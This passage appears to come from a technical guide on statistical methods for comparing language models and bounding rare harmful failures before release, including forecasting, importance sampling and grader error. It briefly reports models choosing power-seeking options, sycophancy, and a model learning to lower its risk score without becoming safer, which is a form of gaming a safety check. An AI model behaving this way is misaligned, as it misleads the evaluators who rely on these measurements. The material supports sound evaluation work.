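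Some faults in a test affect the difference between two models' scores less than they affect the scores themselves. If the grader passes a third of all bad answers, whichever model wrote them, both scores rise and the gap between them shrinks by a third, but the better model still comes out ahead. The ranking is no longer reliable if the grader favors one model's style. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which represents nine countries and the European Union, recommends always using the same graders and scoring criteria for the models being compared. It is more flexible about prompts because a prompt that suits one model may handicap another. For the assistant, it makes sense to test each model with the system prompt it would have once deployed.

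### The paired standard error

Each model's question averages have a variance of 0.0525 (for the candidate, this is the earlier 0.04 + 0.05/4), so each score has a standard error of 0.72 points. If the models had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 1.02 points. The 95% interval for the candidate's lead would then be 1.5 ± 2.0 points, which includes zero.

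When two models answer the same questions, a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses exams to show why this matters. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. The ten-point gap is stronger evidence that the second student is better if both took the same exam.

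To use this information, the evaluator subtracts the current model's average on each question from the candidate's, which gives 1,000 differences dᵢ. Their mean is the difference between the two scores, so its standard error is that of any other mean:

SE = √( Var(d) / n ), where Var(d) = Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2 Cov(s_A, s_B).

With a correlation of 0.6 between the models' question averages, the covariance is 0.6 × 0.0525 = 0.0315. Var(d) is then 0.105 − 0.063 = 0.042 and the standard error is 0.65 points. The interval becomes 1.5 ± 1.3 points, which excludes zero and corresponds to about 2,000 to 28,000 fewer failures a month. To get this narrower interval, the evaluator has to keep the marks for each question but doesn't need to collect more answers. If the questions come in groups, Miller applies the clustered formula to the differences.

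Wang, a researcher at Meta, measured the paired standard error for more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many benchmarks, when each model answered each question once, the paired standard error was close to the standard error of a single model's score. For two models with similar variances, this implies a correlation of about 0.5 between their scores on individual questions. When published scores come without question-level results, a single model's standard error can therefore serve as a rough estimate of the paired one.

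The correlation is much higher when one model is a compressed copy of the other. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend comparing such models with an exact version of McNemar's test, which uses only the questions on which the two models disagree. If the models are equally accurate, each disagreement is as likely to favour one as the other. The evaluator therefore counts the disagreements that went against the new model and calculates the chance of getting at least that many heads by tossing a fair coin once per disagreement. In a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the researchers found a drop of 0.79 points. If the two versions were equally accurate, the chance of a result at least this unfavourable to the compressed one would be about 1 in 60,000. They estimate that ignoring the fact that both models answered the same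 questions would overstate the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2 in typical cases of this kind.

### How small a difference a benchmark can detect

An evaluator can work out before a test whether it is large enough to be worth running. Miller's formula for the number of independent questions is

n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ².

Here δ is the smallest true difference the evaluator wants to detect, and ω² is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' average scores. σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of each model's repeated answers, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per question. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84. In one of Miller's examples, with ω² = 1/9 and no variation between answers, detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions.

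When answers are marked right or wrong, the assistant's figures give an ω² of about 0.013. The answer variances are 0.050 for the candidate and about 0.066 for the current model. The table shows the smallest true difference the company would have an 80% chance of detecting.

| Questions | Unpaired, 4 answers each (points) | Paired, 1 answer each (points) | Paired, 4 answers each (points) | Paired, 16 answers each (points) |
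|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.4 | 7.1 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 5,000 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The company's test was therefore slightly too small to reliably detect a lead of 1.5 points. If that is the true lead, a test of this size would show a significant difference only about 64% of the time. Raising the chance to 80% would take about 1,470 questions.

Repeated answers help more here than they did with a single score, because pairing removes much of the variation between questions and leaves mostly variation between answers to the same question. Wang found the same pattern on real benchmarks. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that score around 50% must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Either pairing or averaging over many answers alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between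 2 and 4.

Tests of agents tend to be small. Wang notes that the leading ones often have fewer than 1,000 tasks, and Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, has fewer than 100. By Wang's rule of thumb, two models that score around 50% on a test with 100 tasks and one attempt at each would need a true gap of about 14 points to be distinguishable.

### Showing that a candidate is not worse

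A candidate may be worth releasing without being better, for instance because it costs less to run. The company then needs evidence that quality has not fallen by much. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes the non-inferiority test for such cases. Before the test, the evaluator fixes a margin Δ, the largest loss that the company would tolerate. The starting assumption is that the candidate is worse by at least Δ, and the evaluator rejects it only if

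d̄ − 1.645 × SE > −Δ,

where d̄ is the candidate's observed lead. A candidate whose true loss is exactly Δ has a 5% chance of passing. On overall success the company's candidate passes easily, because its lower bound is a gain of 0.4 points.

People most often get this wrong with safety measures. Suppose the company also sends each model 200 requests for another customer's personal details. The current model refuses 196 and the candidate refuses 192. They disagree on ten requests, and in seven of those only the current model refuses. A fair coin gives seven or more heads in ten tosses 17% of the time, so an evaluator could truthfully report "no significant difference". Yet the 95% interval for the difference runs from 5.1 points worse to 1.1 points better. The candidate might disclose details in five more of every hundred such requests, and it clearly fails the non-inferiority test with a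 margin of 1 point. The true uncertainty may be greater, since *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* shows that intervals of this type are usually too narrow with fewer than a few hundred observations.

A worse test is also more likely to show no significant difference. With 20 requests instead of 200, almost any candidate would get that result. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) describe a case where the new model is actually 20 points worse, the tolerance is 5 points and the standard error is 10. A company that releases unless it detects harm would release this model 56% of the time, compared with 0.08% under a non-inferiority rule.

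The stricter rule needs much more data. If the candidate and the current model were equally safe and disagreed on 5% of requests, the company would need about 3,100 requests to give the candidate an 80% chance of passing with a 1-point margin. Zhang and colleagues had this problem when they trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. In one experiment, their proposed replacements averaged 95.7% and 95.4% accuracy, against 94.8% for the network already in place. Every replacement still failed, because with only 35 to 37 test images per digit and a tolerance of 3 points, the rule in effect rejects any candidate.

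Small tolerated losses can also add up. If each release is allowed to score 1 point lower than the one before it, the fifth release could score 5 points lower than the original and still pass every test. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every release with one fixed reference model, or setting a limit on the total loss.

### Picking the best of several checkpoints

The calculations so far assume that the company chose the candidate before the test. Developers usually have several checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in training, and they often put forward whichever scored highest. The highest score is partly luck, because each score includes random error. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard error of 0.7 points. The highest of the ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard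 errors above the mean, so the winner will score about 1.1 points above its true rate. With a hundred checkpoints, the excess would be about 1.8 points.

Scores are independent only if each checkpoint answers different questions. When all ten answer the same ones, an easy set raises every score together and doesn't affect which checkpoint wins. If ρ is the correlation between any two scores, the expected excess is

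1.54 × SE × √(1 − ρ).

At a correlation of 0.6, the excess falls from 1.1 points to about 0.7. That is still nearly half of the candidate's 1.5-point lead, and subtracting it would leave a paired interval that includes zero. The excess is smaller if the checkpoints really differ in quality, because the top-scoring checkpoint is then more likely to have scored highest because it is better.

A fresh test set removes the bias that comes from picking the top scorer. The evaluator chooses a candidate on one set of questions, then compares it with the current model on another, where luck on the first set doesn't affect the scores. Someone has to write or collect the second set, and it stops being fresh once the company uses it to choose again. This happens, for example, if a candidate fails and the developers adjust it and retest it on the same questions.

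Zhang and colleagues simulated what happens without this precaution. They generated 100 candidates that were all slightly worse than the tolerance allowed, and released any that passed a non-inferiority test at the 5% level. At least one candidate passed in 97.5% of the trials. Dividing the 5% level by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. The simulated candidates had independent scores, so without the correction, 100 neighbouring checkpoints from one training run would probably produce a false pass less often than 97.5% of the time.

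### Many measures at once

A release test usually covers several measures, such as accuracy on refunds, accuracy in Spanish, tone and refusals. If two models are identical on 20 independent measures, the chance of at least one "significant" difference at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, is to test each of m measures at 5%/m. Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value (the chance of a result at least as extreme if there were no true difference) with 5%/m, the next smallest with 5%/(m − 1), and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold.

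Correcting for multiple comparisons can change which gaps on a leaderboard count as significant. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) re-examined the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant. These three gaps were between 0.8 and 1.3 points, and each would have been significant in an unpaired test on its own. Chandrahas had only the overall scores and so could not run a paired test. With question-level data, a paired test might well have found significant differences between some of these models.

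Whether to correct for multiple comparisons depends on the release rule. If the company would announce an improvement when any one of 20 measures went up, it needs the correction, because each measure adds another chance of a false success. If it requires the new model to be non-inferior on all 20, it can test each measure at the full 5% level. A model that is unacceptable on one measure would still have to pass the test for that measure, and it has at most a 5% chance of doing so, however many other tests there are.

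If a rule blocks a release only when some group of users shows significant harm, correcting for the number of groups makes the rule more lenient. In another simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the new model's loss exceeded the tolerance by a tenth for one group. The corrected rule approved the model 93% of the time with one group and 99.7% of the time with 32. A rule that required non-inferiority in all 32 groups approved it 2.6% of the time. Many of these releases would have done little damage because the loss was so close to the tolerance, but the corrected rule would be just as lenient toward larger losses in a small test.

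Requiring a new model to pass every test can lead a company to reject a good one. A good model with an 80% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests has only about a 1% chance of passing them all. To reduce this risk, the company can use fewer tests or make each test large enough that a good model almost always passes.

### What published comparisons report

Few published comparisons include the information that these methods need. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research* (de Wynter, 2024) examined more than 2,000 papers and found statistical tests in about a quarter of those that claimed a state-of-the-art result, and that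 share fell between 2023 and 2024. The language model GPT-4o labelled the papers, and its labels for statistical tests were correct in 89% of the papers that de Wynter checked by hand, so the true share could be several points higher or lower. Both counts include every kind of statistical test, so paired tests must be rarer.

These reviews stop in 2024, and reporting may have improved since. More recent evidence concerns the settings used to produce each score. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collects 213 published results for OpenAI's GPT-5, and 95% of them omit the temperature, the limit on answer length or both. GPT-5's reported scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, range from 84.7% to 98.9% depending on the source. That 14.2-point range is more than nine times the lead the company is trying to measure. The company should therefore run both models itself, on the same questions and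 with the same grader, rather than take the current model's 88.5% from someone else's report.

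## Bounding failures too rare to appear in testing

Serious failures, such as giving one customer another's bank details, are harder to assess than ordinary mistakes because there are so few to count. The evaluator found none in 10,000 further test conversations with the candidate model. The usual formula gives a failure rate of 0% a standard error of zero, as it did for five right answers to five warranty questions. The evaluator can get a usable figure by calculating how high the true rate could be before finding no failures in the test became very unlikely.

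### The bound from a clean test

If each conversation has the same chance p of a serious failure, independently of the others, the chance that n conversations contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. With n = 10,000, the bound is 3 in 10,000, or about 300 serious failures in a month of 1,000,000 conversations.

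The true number may be far lower, since a model that never fails would also produce a clean test. But a model that fails once in 10,000 conversations, or 100 times a month, would have a 37% chance of producing no failures in a test of this size. Finding one failure would have raised the bound only to 4.7 in 10,000. The calculation also assumes that the evaluator fixed the number of conversations in advance and used a fresh test set, as is also necessary when choosing among checkpoints.

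Showing that the failure rate is at most 1 in a million takes about 3 million clean conversations, or three months of the assistant's traffic. At exactly that rate, the chance of at least one failure in a month is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or 63%. For that chance to fall to 5%, the rate would have to be about 1 in 20 million. Showing this would take about 58 million clean conversations, or almost five years of traffic.

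### Tests that resemble one another

Evaluators seldom write 10,000 conversations from scratch. Suppose the 10,000 here came from 500 templates, each filled in 20 times with different names, products and amounts. Like several questions about one passage, 20 versions of one template provide less information than 20 unrelated conversations.

If outcomes from the same template have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total number of failures across m versions is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for m independent conversations. Dividing the number of tests by this factor gives roughly how many independent tests they are equivalent to. With m = 20 and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the factor is 4.8, so the 10,000 conversations are equivalent to about 2,100 independent ones. The bound rises to roughly 14 in 10,000, or about 1,400 failures a month. If all versions of a template always had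 the same outcome, the 10,000 conversations would be equivalent to only 500 independent ones, and the bound would be 60 in 10,000.

The factor is exact for variances but only approximate for the chance of seeing no failures. For example, if all the failures come from a few templates on which the candidate fails a fifth of the time, the correlation is about 0.2 and the exact bound is about 12 in 10,000.

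The evaluator can't estimate the correlation from a test with zero failures. On the reading test DROP, clustered standard errors could show how much wrong answers clustered because there were wrong answers to compare. In a clean test, all 10,000 marks are identical, so the clustered formula gives a standard error of zero whatever the true correlation is. The evaluator could use the correlation among ordinary mistakes on the same templates, but serious failures may cluster more tightly. It is safer to report the bound for several correlations, or to write more templates and use each one less. At the same correlation of 0.2, using 2,000 templates with five versions each would lower the bound to about 5.4 in 10,000.

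### Correcting for grader error

People can't read hundreds of thousands of conversations, so companies often use another language model to grade them. Suppose 100,000 outputs contain 10 failures, and the grader flags 80% of failures (its sensitivity) and 0.1% of good outputs (its false-positive rate). It will flag 8 failures and about 100 of the 99,990 good outputs. The measured failure rate of about 108 in 100,000 is nearly eleven times the true rate, even though the grader labels 99.9% of the outputs correctly.

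The standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, starts from the two ways in which an output can get flagged, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains. With a true failure rate θ, sensitivity s and false-positive rate f, the expected flagged rate is

r = sθ + f(1 − θ), and so θ = (r − f) / (s − f).

Here the formula gives (0.00108 − 0.001)/(0.8 − 0.001), which recovers the true 1 in 10,000. But the numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in f changes the result greatly. An evaluator who believed that f was 0.09% would calculate about 23 failures instead of 10, and one who believed it was 0.11% would get a negative number. Running the grader on 10,000 outputs that people had labelled good would produce about ten false flags, which is compatible with a false-positive rate anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. *Bias and Uncertainty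 in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of a different instability, which occurs when s is barely larger than f and the denominator is close to zero. That does not happen here, because the denominator is about 0.8.

Because only 108 outputs were flagged, the better remedy is for people to read them all. They would confirm 8 failures, and dividing 8 by the sensitivity gives an estimate of 10 failures in total.

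Missed failures are harder to deal with, and they also weaken the bound from a clean test. The bound from 10,000 clean conversations rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3.75 in 10,000 if the grader catches 80% of serious failures, and to 15 in 10,000 if it catches 20%. The lower figure is plausible. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies language models that grade the work of transaction agents, assumes for illustration that a grader catches about 20% of failures, based on the share of known failure patterns that one grader detected. It concludes that a grader's report of 0% failures cannot bound the true rate without independent human labels. Measuring the share of failures a grader catches requires a set of known failures, which a clean test doesn't provide. The evaluator can have people write some, but invented failures may be easier to spot than real ones.

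### Elicitation probabilities

A test with no failures doesn't measure how likely each conversation was to fail. If a message gets the candidate model to reveal a stranger's details once in 200 attempts, a single attempt will almost always look as harmless as one using a message that never does.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this hidden variation to forecast failures from a smaller test. It defines the elicitation probability of a query (an input) as the probability that the model shows a specified behaviour when it answers the query once. This probability is the equivalent, for a failure, of the average xᵢ in Miller's formula for a success rate. Evaluators can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same query and calculating the share that show the behaviour.

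Models often have a small but non-zero chance of giving a harmful answer to a request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around the models' safety training. Llama 3.1 8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of them. Qwen2.5 7B also started at 1.6% but reached 63.9%, a difference between the two models that the single-answer test did not show.

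Jones and colleagues use elicitation probabilities to define three measures of risk over n queries. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among them, which roughly measures how dangerous the most effective query will be. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once:

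1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ⋯ (1 − pₙ).

Aggregate risk can be high when the other two are low. If each of 1,000,000 messages had an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, no message would look dangerous by itself, but the aggregate risk would be 63%.

### Extrapolating from the ten highest scores

All three measures depend on the highest elicitation probabilities, which a small test is unlikely to include. Jones and colleagues therefore define Q(n) as the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds, and extrapolate it to values of n larger than the test. First they convert each elicitation probability p to a score:

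ψ = −log(−log p).

The score rises with p and spreads out values that would otherwise crowd together near zero. They then rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. For many kinds of data, the largest value in a big sample approximately follows one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores belong to the Gumbel family, which implies that at the top of the range

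log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n gives the forecast score −(log n + b)/a, and reversing the conversion gives Q(n). Part of their case for the Gumbel family is an analogy with the steady way in which language models' errors fall during training, so the main support for the line is how well it predicts.

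For example, suppose an evaluator measures the elicitation probabilities of 1,000 messages and fits a line to them. According to the line, one message in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1%. Along this line, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by two thirds.

| Messages (n) | −log Q(n) | Q(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
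| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.36 | 26% |

The forecast for the worst-query risk in a month is therefore about 26%, compared with about 1% on the fitted line for the worst message in the test. To forecast behaviour frequency, the evaluator finds the n at which Q(n) equals the threshold and takes 1/n. To forecast aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment by drawing elicitation probabilities at random, using the observed values for ordinary queries and the fitted line for the rarest.

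### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues forecast whether models would give out dangerous information on 19 subjects. For each subject, a language model generated 100,000 queries. The researchers repeatedly split these into small evaluation sets and much larger sets that stood in for deployment, and compared each forecast with the result on the larger set. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants.

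Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, 72% of worst-query forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If this average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the ones outside a factor of ten missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of the probabilities must have been tiny, because the average error in probability was below 0.02.

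The researchers compared their method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. For worst-query risk, the baseline's average error was 2.4 powers of ten. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. Underestimates matter more than overestimates for a release decision because they make a model look safer than it is. For behaviour frequency, the gap was wider, with a typical error of a factor of about 6 for the Gumbel method and about 4,500 for the baseline. Larger evaluation sets made the baseline's frequency forecasts worse, perhaps because the curve mostly describes ordinary queries and a small error at its far end greatly changes the estimated frequency. For aggregate risk, forecast from 1,000 queries, the average error was 1.3 powers of ten for the Gumbel method and 2.5 for the baseline.

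In most of these tests, the researchers took a shortcut by calculating the probability of one particular harmful text, which takes a single pass through the model. This left out answers that gave the same information in other words. As a more realistic check, they sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and searched the answers for a keyword. In this check, forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. When a query with an elicitation probability above 50% appeared only in the larger set of queries, the forecast predicted it 75% of the time.

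Another experiment is closer to the company's situation, because no one was trying to misuse the model. The researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was under each one to choose a power-seeking or similarly undesirable option in multiple-choice questions. The average error in forecasting worst-query risk was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The errors rose to 0.14 and 0.18 when no prompt in the evaluation set had made the undesirable option the more likely choice, which is when a company would most need a forecast. Jones and colleagues also point out that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from what it does in open conversation.

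### Kinds of input that the test lacks

The method's main assumption is that the test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues changed only the number of queries, by at most a factor of a thousand. They acknowledge that real users may adapt their queries to the model or use it in new ways. They also give no margin of error for a forecast, although a line fitted to ten points can shift a good deal when the evaluator draws a new sample of test queries.

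*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines where the errors come from and separates two assumptions behind the forecast. The first is that the relationship between log S and the score stays straight as far out as the deployment reaches, and the second is that the test contains the kinds of query that will score highest in deployment. If scores rise faster than the line, the forecast is too low, and if they level off, it is too high. Random error in the ten highest scores, under the usual way of plotting them, also tends to make the forecast too high, which may be one reason why fewer than half of the original forecasts were underestimates.

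Omitting a kind of query from the test always lowers the forecast, and the fitted line would not show the error. Suppose that one message in 10,000 comes from someone posing as the company's fraud department, and that the candidate is much more likely to disclose details to them. A test of 1,000 random messages has a 90% chance of including none of these, but a month of traffic would include about 100. If the test includes none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary messages, and the line describes only those.

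Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on a public collection of messages to chatbots, in which some conversations are labelled "toxic". Using the toxic ones, they forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. This is one behaviour on one set of messages, but real users wrote those messages, and the record is worse than the 34% that Jones and colleagues reported.

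They also prove that, however small the overall difference between the test and deployment distributions on two standard measures, the worst query in a large enough deployment can be arbitrarily worse than the test distribution implies. Their construction adds a new kind of query that makes up only two in every n. In the assistant's traffic, this would be two conversations a month, far too few to show up in a comparison of typical messages. Reweighting the test to match a new mix of customers wouldn't help, because the test contains no messages of this kind.

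They propose training the model so that its highest scores fall on the line. In two artificial settings, this reduced the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 and about 60. They caution that a model can learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, so a company that trained its model this way would need separate tests. The original study used models from 2024 and the follow-up used open models of modest size, so neither shows how well the method works on the largest current models.

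### Testing more where failures are likely

Forecasting is one response to a shortage of failures. Another is to spend more of the test on conversations where failures are likely, then correct for having done so. In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the traffic into groups called strata and samples each one separately. If stratum h makes up a share W_h of all conversations, has a failure rate p_h and receives n_h tests, the overall estimate and its variance are

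p̂ = Σ W_h p̂_h and Var(p̂) = Σ W_h² p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h.

The variance is smallest when the number of tests in each stratum, n_h, is proportional to W_h√(p_h(1 − p_h)), where W_h is the stratum's share of traffic and p_h is its failure rate. A small stratum with a high failure rate should therefore get a larger share of the tests than its share of traffic.

Suppose that 2% of the assistant's conversations concern access to an account, and that the candidate fails seriously in 4 out of 1,000 of these and in 2 out of a million others. It would then fail about 82 times a month, a rate of 8.2 in 100,000 conversations. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain fewer than one failure on average, and the standard error would be 9.1 in 100,000, which is larger than the rate itself. If the evaluator instead samples 5,000 account conversations and 5,000 others, about 20 failures should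 appear among the account conversations, and the standard error of the overall rate falls to 2.7 in 100,000. A simple random sample would need about 117,000 conversations to be as precise.

The gain from stratifying depends on knowing where the failures are. If none of the 10,000 stratified conversations contained a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 5.9 in 10,000, almost twice the bound from a random sample of the same size. The bound is higher because half the tests went to 2% of the traffic, which left fewer for the other 98%. An evaluator who suspects the wrong stratum can therefore learn less than one who samples at random.

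### Importance sampling

Importance sampling applies the same idea to individual outputs. The evaluator samples answers from a different distribution, called the proposal, that produces failures more often, and gives each failure a weight that cancels the extra frequency. Angell and colleagues estimate the elicitation probability of a query c as

p̂(c) = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ | c) / q(xᵢ | c),

where x₁ to x_k are answers from the proposal. The function h is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and p and q are the probabilities that the original model and the proposal give to the answer. Suppose the original model fails once in 10,000 answers and the proposal once in 20. Among 500 answers from the original, the evaluator would expect 0.05 failures. Among 500 from the proposal there should be about 25, with an average weight of 1/500, and 25 × (1/500)/500 gives the original rate of 1 in 10,000.

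Angell and colleagues built the proposal from the model under test. They used activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal signals as it generates text, to make harmful answers more likely. To keep the proposal close to the original model, they mixed the steered and original models' probabilities for each token and switched to the original after the first part of an answer. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

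This reduces the computation needed for repeated sampling, which Jones and colleagues found to be high. Angell and colleagues used their estimates to forecast the worst-query risk among 7,725 reworded versions of 309 harmful requests, treating 30% of the versions as the test and the rest as deployment. The forecasts were close, but if the researchers split the versions at random without regard to the original request, nearly every request had versions in both groups, which made forecasting easier than it would be for new requests. In the same experiment, paraphrases that were not meant to trick the model could change the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be far off for another customer's wording.

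For the estimate to be correct on average, the proposal must be able to produce every failure that the original model can. In practice, it must also produce each kind often enough. If it doesn't, a few enormous weights make the estimate erratic, or the estimate collapses, a problem that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage. Suppose that half of the model's failures, 5 in 100,000 answers, are of a kind that the proposal produces only once in a million answers. In a sample of 500 answers, the evaluator will almost certainly see none of these and will report about half the true failure rate, with a small standard error. If one does appear, its weight of 50 will push the estimate above 10%. The evaluator can't detect the underestimate from the sample, because the sample contains none of the missing failures.

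Direct sampling from the original model doesn't have this problem. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) try to keep that advantage by sampling only from the original and periodically shifting effort toward unfinished answers that look more likely to end in the failure. Both approaches use the model's internal workings, which a company that rents its model from a supplier usually can't see. Schwarzer and Niekum also object to methods that produce failures on purpose, because severe failures may do harm even in a test. An assistant that can issue refunds or change accounts would need to be tested on an isolated copy of the refund and account systems.

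Evaluators can also apply importance sampling to the inputs. Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) found this more accurate on small models than extrapolating from the models' internal values, and both methods better than ordinary random sampling. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses a search that gradually concentrates on the inputs where a model tends to fail. For models with error rates between about 0.1% and 0.01%, it reports standard errors of around 1% of the error rate. Failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4 among models that all scored above 99.9%.

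*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only a model's replies. It calculates a small probability by multiplying larger ones. The evaluator sends a batch of random prompts, keeps those with the worst replies, generates variations of them whose replies are at least as bad, and repeats. If each of three rounds keeps the worst tenth and a quarter of the final batch crosses the threshold for a failure, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.25, or 1 in 4,000. Eshra and colleagues applied the method to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and estimated the chance of excessively long replies with as few as 200 evaluations. But their prompts were strings of tokens that a random procedure picked from another model's vocabulary, and they state that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour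 occurs in deployment. The company could use these probabilities to compare the candidate with the current model under identical conditions, but not to replace the figure of 300 failures a month.

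## Checking how test conditions differ from real use

The margins and bounds so far describe only the population of outputs that the evaluator sampled. With a hundred times as many questions, the candidate's margin of 1.4 points would shrink to about 0.14, but the forecast for next month could still be five points off because customers ask about different topics from those in the test.

### A different mix of questions

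Suppose the 1,000 test questions fall into three categories, and the company's customers ask many more technical questions than the test contains.

| Category | Share of test | Share of use | Success rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 50% | 20% | 95% | 0.4 |
| Account | 30% | 30% | 90% | 1 |
| Technical | 20% | 50% | 77.5% | 2.5 |

Weighting each category's success rate by its share of the test gives an overall rate of 90%. Weighting by shares in real use gives 84.75%, or 152,500 failures a month instead of 100,000. The model's success rate within each category is unchanged, yet the new overall rate is far outside the interval of 88.6% to 91.4%.

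A difference between the inputs or conditions in a test and those in use is called distribution shift. When only the mix of categories shifts, the evaluator can correct for it by reweighting, with the same weighted sum as in stratified sampling:

r̂_use = Σ q_g r̂_g = (1/n) Σ wᵢ sᵢ, where wᵢ = q_g / p_g.

Here p_g is the share of category g in the test, q_g is its share in real use, r̂_g is the success rate in that category, and sᵢ is the score on question i. Each technical question counts 2.5 times and each billing question 0.4 times.

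Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because half of it now depends on 200 technical questions. The effective sample size is a rough measure of the loss:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² = 1,000² / 1,630 ≈ 613.

The reweighted test is therefore about as informative as 613 questions drawn from the real-use mix, which suggests a margin of 1.8 points. But this formula uses only the weights, and results vary more on technical questions than on the others. The candidate had an even chance on 200 of the 1,000 questions. If 50 of those were about billing, 60 about accounts and 90 technical, which fits the success rates in the table, the margin is 2.2 points. An evaluator who knew the mix beforehand could have reduced the margin to 1.6 points by drawing 200 billing, 300 account and 500 technical questions.

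The loss is worse when the category that matters most has only a few questions. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) uses a form of partial pooling that combines each category's own result with a prediction from the model's results elsewhere. On multiple-choice benchmarks, this reduced the mean squared error by an average of 30% compared with using each category's own result alone. That average counts every category equally, but the company depends heavily on one. Suppose the test had only 20 technical questions and the method gave equal weight to their result and to a prediction of 90%. It would estimate the technical success rate at about 84% on average, making the overall forecast about 3 points too high.

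Reweighting also assumes that the candidate does equally well on a category's test questions and its real ones. A difference in wording alone can break this assumption. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work by the UK AI Security Institute on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Scores on the institute's scale differed by 24 percentage points between prompts phrased as questions and prompts phrased in other ways. Splitting the categories further, by wording or length, would capture more such differences but leave fewer test questions in each category.

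### Kinds of question missing from the test

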